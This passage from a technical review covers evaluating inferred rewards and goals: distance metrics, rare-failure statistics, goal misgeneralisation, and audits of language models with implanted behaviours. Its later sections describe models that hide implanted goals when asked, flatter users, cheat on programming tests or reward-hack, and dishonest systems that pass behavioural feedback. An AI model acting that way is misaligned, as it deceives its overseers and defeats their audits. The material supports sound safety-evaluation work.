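STARC also did better in experiments. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, its correlation with regret was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. Estimating STARC by sampling is less reliable. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with an equivalent one, a random one and its exact opposite. The estimates were 0.45, 0.69 and 0.85, when the equivalent should have scored 0 and the opposite 1. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but someone who read the 0.45 as a real difference would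 have rejected a reward equivalent to the true one.

STARC needs samples from the environment where the reward will be used, so EPIC is more suitable if that environment is unknown. Gleave and colleagues note that no measure can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment, because all policies do equally well in an environment where actions have no effect.

### The three actions again

For a single choice, the distance can be calculated by hand. With a random reference policy, canonicalising a reward means subtracting its average. The true values (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, −1), and the inferred values (2, 0, 1) become (1, −1, 0). Both have length √2. After dividing each by √2, their difference is (0, 1, −1)/√2, which has length 1. The distance is half that length, or 0.5. The correlation between the two rewards is also 0.5, which gives an EPIC distance of 0.5.

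The table compares several inferred rewards with the true values (2, 1, 0). Each loss is a share of the difference between the best and worst available outcomes:

| Inferred values | Distance | Loss with all three actions | Loss without the first action | Worst loss from any switch of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 10, 0) | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.26 | 0% | 0% or 100% (tie) | 50% |
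| (2, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.50 | 50% | 0% | 75% |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.71 | 0% or 100% (tie) | 100% | 100% |
| (0, 1, 2) | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two rewards at distance 0.5 lead to errors in opposite circumstances. An agent maximising (2, 0, 1) chooses the best action until the first action is removed, whereas an agent maximising (1, 2, 0) chooses the best action only after that. The distance measures how wrong a reward could be across all possible choices, so it can't replace a regret test in the environment where someone will use the reward.

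The 75% comes from policies that choose at random. Under the values (2, 0, 1), an even mix of the first two actions is worth 1, the same as always taking the third. Under the true values, the mix is worth 1.5 and the third action is worth 0, so switching from the mix to the third action loses 1.5 of the 2 points at stake.

Distances are comparable only if the evaluator calculates them the same way. For example, if the reference policy always takes the first action, canonicalising subtracts that action's value instead of the average, and the distance between (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) becomes 0.32.

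### Slightly wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Skalse and Abate use STARC to measure how much error a wrong assumption about the demonstrator can cause in the inferred reward. Some wrong assumptions are harmless. For example, if the demonstrator is noisily rational and the learner assumes the wrong β, the inferred reward has the wrong scale but still ranks every policy correctly.

A wrong discount factor is much more dangerous. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.99 when the true value is 0.98. It can't rule out a reward that includes a large shaping term, 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), because the term has no effect on behaviour under the assumed discount. Under the true discount, only 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would have no effect, so the learned reward could contain an extra bonus of 0.01Φ(s′) for entering s′. If one state has a potential of 1,000, the bonus for entering it is 10, which could outweigh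 every real reward in the task.

Making the discount error smaller doesn't remove the problem, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, no method that relies on the usual models of the demonstrator can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about how likely each action is to lead to each state.

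They describe 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two rewards have almost nothing in common. Their own formula gives a different figure. If θ is the angle between the two canonical rewards, the distance is

$$d=\tfrac12\sqrt{2-2\cos\theta}=\sin(\theta/2)$$

Orthogonal rewards, which are at 90 degrees, have a distance of about 0.71. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees, as in the three-action example. The mistake doesn't affect the proof, but it does affect how to interpret the scale. An error of 0.5 is still serious. In a large environment, a random reward will usually be close to 0.71 from the true one, so 0.71 is the baseline for an uninformed guess.

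Small errors in the observed policy can also matter. An agent that takes one of two actions 50.1% of the time slightly prefers it. If a finite sample happens to show 49.9%, the inferred reward has the opposite sign, and normalising it makes its distance from the true reward 1. Taking the wrong action loses little reward in the original setting, but a more consistent agent that acted on the inferred reward would take it every time.

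These are worst cases, and a learner biased towards small rewards, or limited to rewards built from a few sensible features, may never choose the huge shaping term. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the candidates in this way but warn that they must include the true reward.

### When nobody knows the true reward

Regret, EPIC and STARC all need the true reward for comparison. Benchmark designers have it because they wrote it, but an evaluator studying a real person or ship has only substitutes for it.

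One substitute for the true reward is a reward learned from a much larger set of human data. If the substitute is at most 0.1 from the true reward, and a new reward is 0.2 from the substitute, then the new reward is at most 0.3 from the true one. This bound is guaranteed only if the 0.1 figure is correct, which the evaluator usually has to assume.

Another option is to infer the reward several times, with different methods or data, and compare the results. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large group of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods make different assumptions, but if they all treat the same systematic mistake as a preference, they will produce the same wrong reward.

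Disagreement between inferred rewards is stronger evidence than agreement, because if two of them are 0.4 apart, at least one must be 0.2 or more from the true reward. An evaluator can therefore repeat the inference with several plausible discount factors and measure the distance between the resulting rewards. If the best action differs between these rewards, the evaluator can look for a situation where the demonstrator must choose between those actions and observe the choice.

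## Choosing metrics when safety depends on the inference

People sometimes rely on a model of another agent to prevent harm. A monitoring system may need to predict that an AI agent is about to delete the wrong files. A company may want to know whether an imitator has learned its demonstrator's caution as well as its skill. In such cases, a few errors matter far more than the rest, so a score that weights every error equally can rank the more dangerous model higher.

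### Rare, costly actions

Suppose an agent acts harmfully in one state in 1,000. A model that never predicts a harmful action is still right 99.9% of the time about whether the next action will be harmful. In a test on 100,000 recorded states, 100 of the agent's actions are harmful. A second model predicts 80 of these but also raises 400 false alarms:

| | Never predicts harm | Sometimes predicts harm |
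|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.58% |
| Recall: share of harmful actions predicted | 0% | 80% |
| Precision: share of alarms that are correct | no alarms | 17% |
| Cost per 1,000 states | 100 | 24 |

The last row is a *cost-weighted error*, which adds up the mistakes after weighting them by type, here 100 for each missed harmful action and 1 for each false alarm. People may disagree about these weights, so it helps to report the ratio at which the ranking changes. The second model has the lower weighted error whenever a miss is weighted more than five times as heavily as a false alarm.

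Scoring only the model's most probable action can make a useful model look useless. Even in a dangerous state, the agent may act harmfully only 5% of the time, so a perfect model's top choice is a harmless action. If missing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, as assumed above, an alarm is justified whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. The evaluator should therefore check that the model is well calibrated at low probabilities, where most of these decisions fall.

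Recall is also hard to measure precisely, because it depends only on the harmful cases. A test with 10,000 states would contain about ten harmful cases, and predicting eight of them is compatible with a true recall from 49% to 94%.

Average recall can hide a group of states where the model fails. For example, the second model might predict 76 of 80 harmful actions in familiar software but only 4 of 20 in new software. Evaluators call such groups *slices* and report the worst one as well as the average. They should choose the slices beforehand, because the worst of many noisy results looks bad even when nothing is wrong. If true recall is 80% in every slice, and each of 20 slices has 50 harmful actions, the lowest measured recall will typically be around 70%.

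Recall on harmful actions matters when the model is used to predict the agent. If the model will act in the agent's place, never acting harmfully would be an improvement on the agent, so the metric should be how often the model causes harm in its own live runs.

### What clean runs establish

Sometimes an evaluator tests an imitator and nothing goes wrong. If each run has an independent probability p of failure, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

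$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. This is the *rule of three*. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. (The two-sided Wilson interval from earlier gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3%.) The true rate may be much lower, but the runs can't show that. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure.

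*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to eight public sets of prompts that test whether language models produce harmful outputs. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful responses, and seven of the eight sets are large enough. Ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, but the largest set has 2,100. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT.

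The bound also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the evaluator catches only half of an imitator's failures, the bound after 300 runs with no recorded failures is 2%. Repeating scenarios also weakens the bound. If the 300 runs are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and each scenario always has the same outcome, the evaluator has 30 independent observations and a bound of about 10%.

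The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. A driving system with 300 clean runs in daylight could fail every time at night. If a developer fixes a failure and repeats the same runs, a clean result is weak evidence about new runs, because the developer has fitted the system to that test.

Counting clean runs also ignores how close each one came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead use the probability that each query produces a harmful behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. A query with a 1 in 10,000 probability will almost always look safe if tried once. They found that the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with the number of queries, and used this to forecast behaviour at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast depends on the pattern continuing,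 so it could miss failures from kinds of query absent from the sample.

A developer who has found several kinds of failure may want to know whether there are others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) studies upper bounds on the probability that the next output will show a new kind of failure. The bounds are designed to hold even if the developer decides when to stop testing based on the results so far.

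### Goals that training does not separate

More runs under the same conditions can't reveal an error that appears only under different ones. Learning the wrong goal can cause such an error. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to run past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

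In this kind of failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Here the agent learned from rewards, not demonstrations, but anyone inferring its goal from the training runs would face the ambiguity described in the previous section, because every run fits "get the coin" and "go right" equally well.

The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. The table shows what each possible goal predicts:

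| Situation | Get the coin | Reach the end wall | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end, as in training | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Runs to the end |
| Coin elsewhere | Stops at the coin | Passes the coin | Passes the coin |
| Wall that the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes through the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on how often it would stop there under the same conditions is about 2.6%. The agent's critic, the component that estimated future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so an evaluator who inferred the goal from the critic alone would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

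Langosco and colleagues also needed a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident. They calculated how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this baseline predicted, so "move right" does not fully describe its behaviour.

Some ambiguities have no correct answer until a person says what they wanted. In another test, an agent trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour.

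A capable agent with the wrong goal can do worse than one that acts at random. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested the kind of agent that DeepMind devised the cultural transmission metric for. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, even though it could observe its penalties. When they turned its view upside down instead, it just got stuck.

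An agent's own success can also create the new situation. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents had to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on runs of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In runs of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps did not have this problem. Evaluators should therefore include runs longer than those in training.

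These examples show that training success is weak evidence about an agent's goal. They don't show how often agents learn the wrong goal because, as Shah and colleagues point out, the researchers designed many of the environments to produce this failure.

### Finding situations where the goals disagree

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which versions of an environment, called levels, can separate an intended goal from a *proxy goal*, a goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal loses more than a chosen amount C under the intended goal.

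Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always follows the proxy goal can lose nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training that accepts any policy within ε of the best will accept this one. But if a share β of the levels in real use is distinguishing, the policy's average loss in real use can exceed βC.

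*Minimax regret* training removes this gap by judging a policy on the levels where it does worst:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\Lambda}\;\Bigl[\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda)\Bigr]$$

Here V is the return under the intended goal and Λ is any distribution over the levels. A policy within ε of the optimum loses at most ε however the levels change, as long as the new levels come from the same set.

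In experiments, a simulated mouse was trained to find cheese in a maze. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random, the mouse tended to go to the corner where the cheese usually was, unless about 10% of the training levels distinguished the two goals by putting the cheese elsewhere. In a second maze, where the mouse had to tell the cheese from a dish, about 1% was enough. Methods that selected high-regret levels taught the intended goal in the first maze with only 1% distinguishing levels. The best of these methods worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

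That version could calculate the best possible return on each level, which is rarely possible outside simple simulations. With estimated returns, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a more complex environment with keys and chests. All the methods also needed a reliable reward signal on the distinguishing levels.

If two goals lead to different actions in only one level in 10,000, then a set of 300 random tests has a 3% chance of including such a level. Evaluators can make much better use of 300 tests by listing several plausible goals and searching for levels where those goals lead to different actions.

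### Wrong goal or failed attempt?

An agent that misses the coin may want something else, or it may simply be bad at the game. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing two explanations of a run τ. In one, the agent pursues some goal R from a list of possible goals:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R \eta(R)\,p(\tau\mid R)$$

where η(R) is the probability given to each goal before seeing the run. In the other, the run comes from a "device" that follows a rule without pursuing a goal. On a small grid, one policy kept going to the place where the goal had been during training. The negative log probability of its run was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the agent explanation fitted much better. For a policy that got lost from a new starting point, the figures were 72 and 69, slightly favouring the device. The calculation soon becomes impractical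 in larger environments.

Language models make the question harder because they may misunderstand their surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through text versions of grid mazes. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

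In another maze with two equally short routes, the researchers put a useless key on one of them. The share of optimal moves rose from 74.3% to 76.0%, but the success rate fell from 75.5% to 71.4%. An evaluator would reach opposite conclusions about the key's effect depending on which measure they used. However, with about 100 pairs of runs, the drop in success is only about four runs, so chance could explain both changes.

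Arghal and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to decode the model's map of the maze (its own position, the walls and the goal) from its internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. This supports the idea that many errors came from mistaken beliefs about the maze rather than a different goal.

There are reasons to be cautious about that conclusion. The 57.9% figure needs a baseline, because a random wrong move would sometimes be right on the decoded map too. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded one. Changing internal activity in a single layer, at the positions the probes used, did not change the model's actions, so the experiment did not establish that the decoded beliefs caused its moves.

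### Inferring what a language model pursues

Researchers can check an inferred goal most directly if they chose the goal themselves. Three recent projects do this in different ways.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a classifier that scores how toxic a text is. They trained a language model to lower this score, which made it the "expert", and kept a copy of the original model for comparison. Both models continued the same prompts. The method then inferred a reward R under which the expert's text o<sup>+</sup> would usually beat the original model's text o<sup>−</sup>:

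$$P(o^+\text{ preferred to }o^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,(R(o^+)-R(o^-))}}$$

where α is a fixed constant. The method produces a probability distribution over possible rewards, so it can also show how uncertain the inference is.

An audit counts as successful if retraining the original model on the inferred reward proceeds much as it does with the true reward and reduces toxicity by a similar amount. Bou and colleagues supplied the data in five rounds. With the rewards from later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. With the reward from the first round, the retrained model avoided toxic words by repeating itself and breaking off, so the inferred reward had missed something important.

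In a second test, the true reward was a model that scored helpfulness. The inferred reward ranked the expert's text above the original model's in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures how often the inferred reward favours the expert's text, which is slightly different from how often it agrees with the true reward, because the expert's text sometimes has the lower true reward.

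The distribution over rewards also became narrower with each round. This is weaker evidence than retraining, because a method with a wrong assumption can become more certain of a wrong answer as it sees more data.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, also compare a model before and after training, but use five existing reward models as the known truth. For each prompt x, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the original, and fit a reward that identifies the trained model's response:

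$$P(\text{response } i)=\frac{e^{R(x,\tau_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,\tau_j)}}$$

Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves this probability unchanged. The method can therefore learn from the comparison which response to a prompt is better, but not whether a good response to one prompt is worth more than a good response to another.

Success here means that the inferred reward ranks responses like the true one and produces a similar model when used for training. The five rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and averaged about 0.86, so the summary's figure of 0.89 is the best result. Models retrained on the inferred rewards won 45.8% to 49.2% of GPT-4-judged comparisons against the original experts, where 50% would mean no preference. They also recovered about 94% of the expert's gain in true reward, compared with 68% for plain imitation of the expert's responses.

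Beigi and colleagues then looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward, for example by padding its answers. Their detector rated a randomly chosen hacked response as more likely to be hacked than a randomly chosen clean one 86% to 91% of the time. It needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so it is poorly suited to finding kinds that nobody has anticipated.

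A detector that does well on such a test can still produce mostly false alarms in use. Suppose it flags 80% of hacked responses and 10% of clean ones. If half of the responses are hacked, 89% of its alarms are correct. If one in 1,000 is hacked, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

Unlike either project, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) requires the investigator to discover a goal from an open-ended range of possibilities, which is harder. Its 56 language models each have one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests in policy discussions, and do not admit to it when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model and submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the implanted behaviour.

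The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Average success across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on the method used to train the target models. Success also varied by behaviour. Using only conversation, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17.

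Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. One tool detected features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

The scoring rule rewards a correct guess but does not penalise the other nine. Someone who already knew the 14 behaviours could list the same ten every time and succeed on 71% of the models without examining any of them. The agent did not have that list, but some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are obvious guesses. A fixed list of common suspicions would be a useful baseline. Auditing models with nothing implanted would also help show how often the agent reports a problem that isn't there, but that test would need care because ordinary models have quirks of their own.

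### Do implanted behaviours resemble natural ones?

In all three projects, researchers know the model's goal because they planted it. Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise unintentionally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas an unintended behaviour might be more diffuse. Toxicity is also visible in a few words, while an unintended goal might affect behaviour only in rare situations.

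*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives some evidence that how test models are built matters. It studied "model organisms", which are models that researchers build with a deliberate flaw to study it, in this case biases in clinical decisions. Audits that used only a model's outputs tended to be more successful when the model mentioned its bias more often (rank correlation 0.79). A high success rate may therefore reflect how often the test models mention their biases as much as how good the auditor is.

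Models that seem more natural can be either harder or easier to audit. Among models with a gender bias, one tool that reads internal activity revealed less about the bias in those that kept more of the original model's conversational quality (a rank correlation of −0.40). But among models with a racial bias, it revealed more in those that were more accurate on the clinical task (+0.49).

These benchmarks are useful for comparing auditing methods and for showing that a method fails. A method that misses most implanted behaviours deserves little trust on natural ones. We can be much less confident that a method that finds implanted behaviours will also find natural ones, so a 58% success rate on AuditBench doesn't imply a 58% chance of finding an unintended goal in a new model.

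### Actions, outcomes or goals

Action-level measures are most suitable when a single action is itself the harm, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. A monitor has to predict the action before it happens, because measuring the outcome comes too late to prevent the harm. Scoring actions also takes little enough compute to cover the thousands of states needed to bound the rate of a rare failure. The evaluator can present a dangerous state directly instead of waiting for a live run to reach it, and doesn't have to assume anything about the agent's goals.

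Outcome measures are better when harm comes from small errors that compound over a live run. They also allow for methods the demonstrator never used, as long as the list of bad outcomes is complete.

Outcome metrics can miss differences in behaviour, because very different behaviour can lead to the same result. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They recommend changing the environment to expose such differences. In one study they cite, a very simple controller for walking robots was competitive with learned policies on standard tests. When the researchers added noise to the sensors, the learned policies got much worse, but the simple controller kept working because it did not use the sensors.

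Measuring goals is worth attempting because nobody can test every situation. If evaluators knew what an agent wanted and what it could do, they could anticipate its behaviour in situations that neither the recordings nor the live runs contain. Shah and colleagues' agent illustrates the need for this, since it failed so badly because it was skilled at following and had the wrong guide.

But behaviour can't settle the question completely. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an AI system that honestly answers questions about things its developers can't observe, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest system and one that gives whatever answer its evaluators would accept can receive identical feedback during training. The theorem doesn't show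 that the dishonest system is likely. An evaluator who sees only checkable answers has the same difficulty telling the two systems apart.

For now, goal inference is therefore more useful for suggesting tests than for replacing them. If an audit suggests that a model favours one country, an evaluator can write policy questions where that preference would change the answer, and score the model's responses directly. An audit that finds nothing is a poor reason to test less, because nobody knows how often these methods miss goals that arise unintentionally.

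### A procedure

Suppose a company wants a model to handle invoices by imitating its accounts clerk, who pays most of them but holds suspicious ones for checking.

The company should first identify the harmful error, which is paying a fraudulent invoice. The main measure is then the share of fraudulent invoices that the imitator pays, not its overall agreement with the clerk. The company should also measure how many genuine invoices the imitator holds, because an imitator that held every invoice would never pay a fraudulent one.

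Next, the company has to choose the states to test. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample would contain very few, so the company should build a set of realistic fraudulent invoices. Some of these should help distinguish between explanations of the clerk's behaviour. If every invoice the clerk put on hold was for a large amount and had new bank details, the imitator may have learned to react to either feature. The test therefore needs small invoices with new bank details and large ones with familiar details.

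The company should set the number of tests and the passing threshold before seeing any results. To show with 95% confidence that the imitator pays fewer than 1% of fraudulent invoices, it could require the imitator to pay none of 300 fraudulent test invoices, or at most one of 475. If it starts with 300 and extends the test to 475 after a single failure, an imitator that pays 1% of fraudulent invoices has a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

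Testing the imitator on fraudulent invoices takes far fewer runs than testing it on randomly chosen ones. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent and the imitator pays at most 1% of those, it makes a fraudulent payment on at most one invoice in 100,000. Showing this with randomly chosen invoices would take about 300,000 runs without a fraudulent payment. Testing on fraudulent invoices is valid only if they resemble real fraud.

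Finally, the company should report what the test could not have detected. If the 300 invoices cover four kinds of fraud equally, the upper limit for any one kind is about 4%, not 1%, and the test sets no limit for a fifth kind. If the clerk's decisions supplied the correct answers, the test would also miss any fraud that fools the clerk. It also could not show how the imitator will perform once fraudsters learn which invoices it pays.
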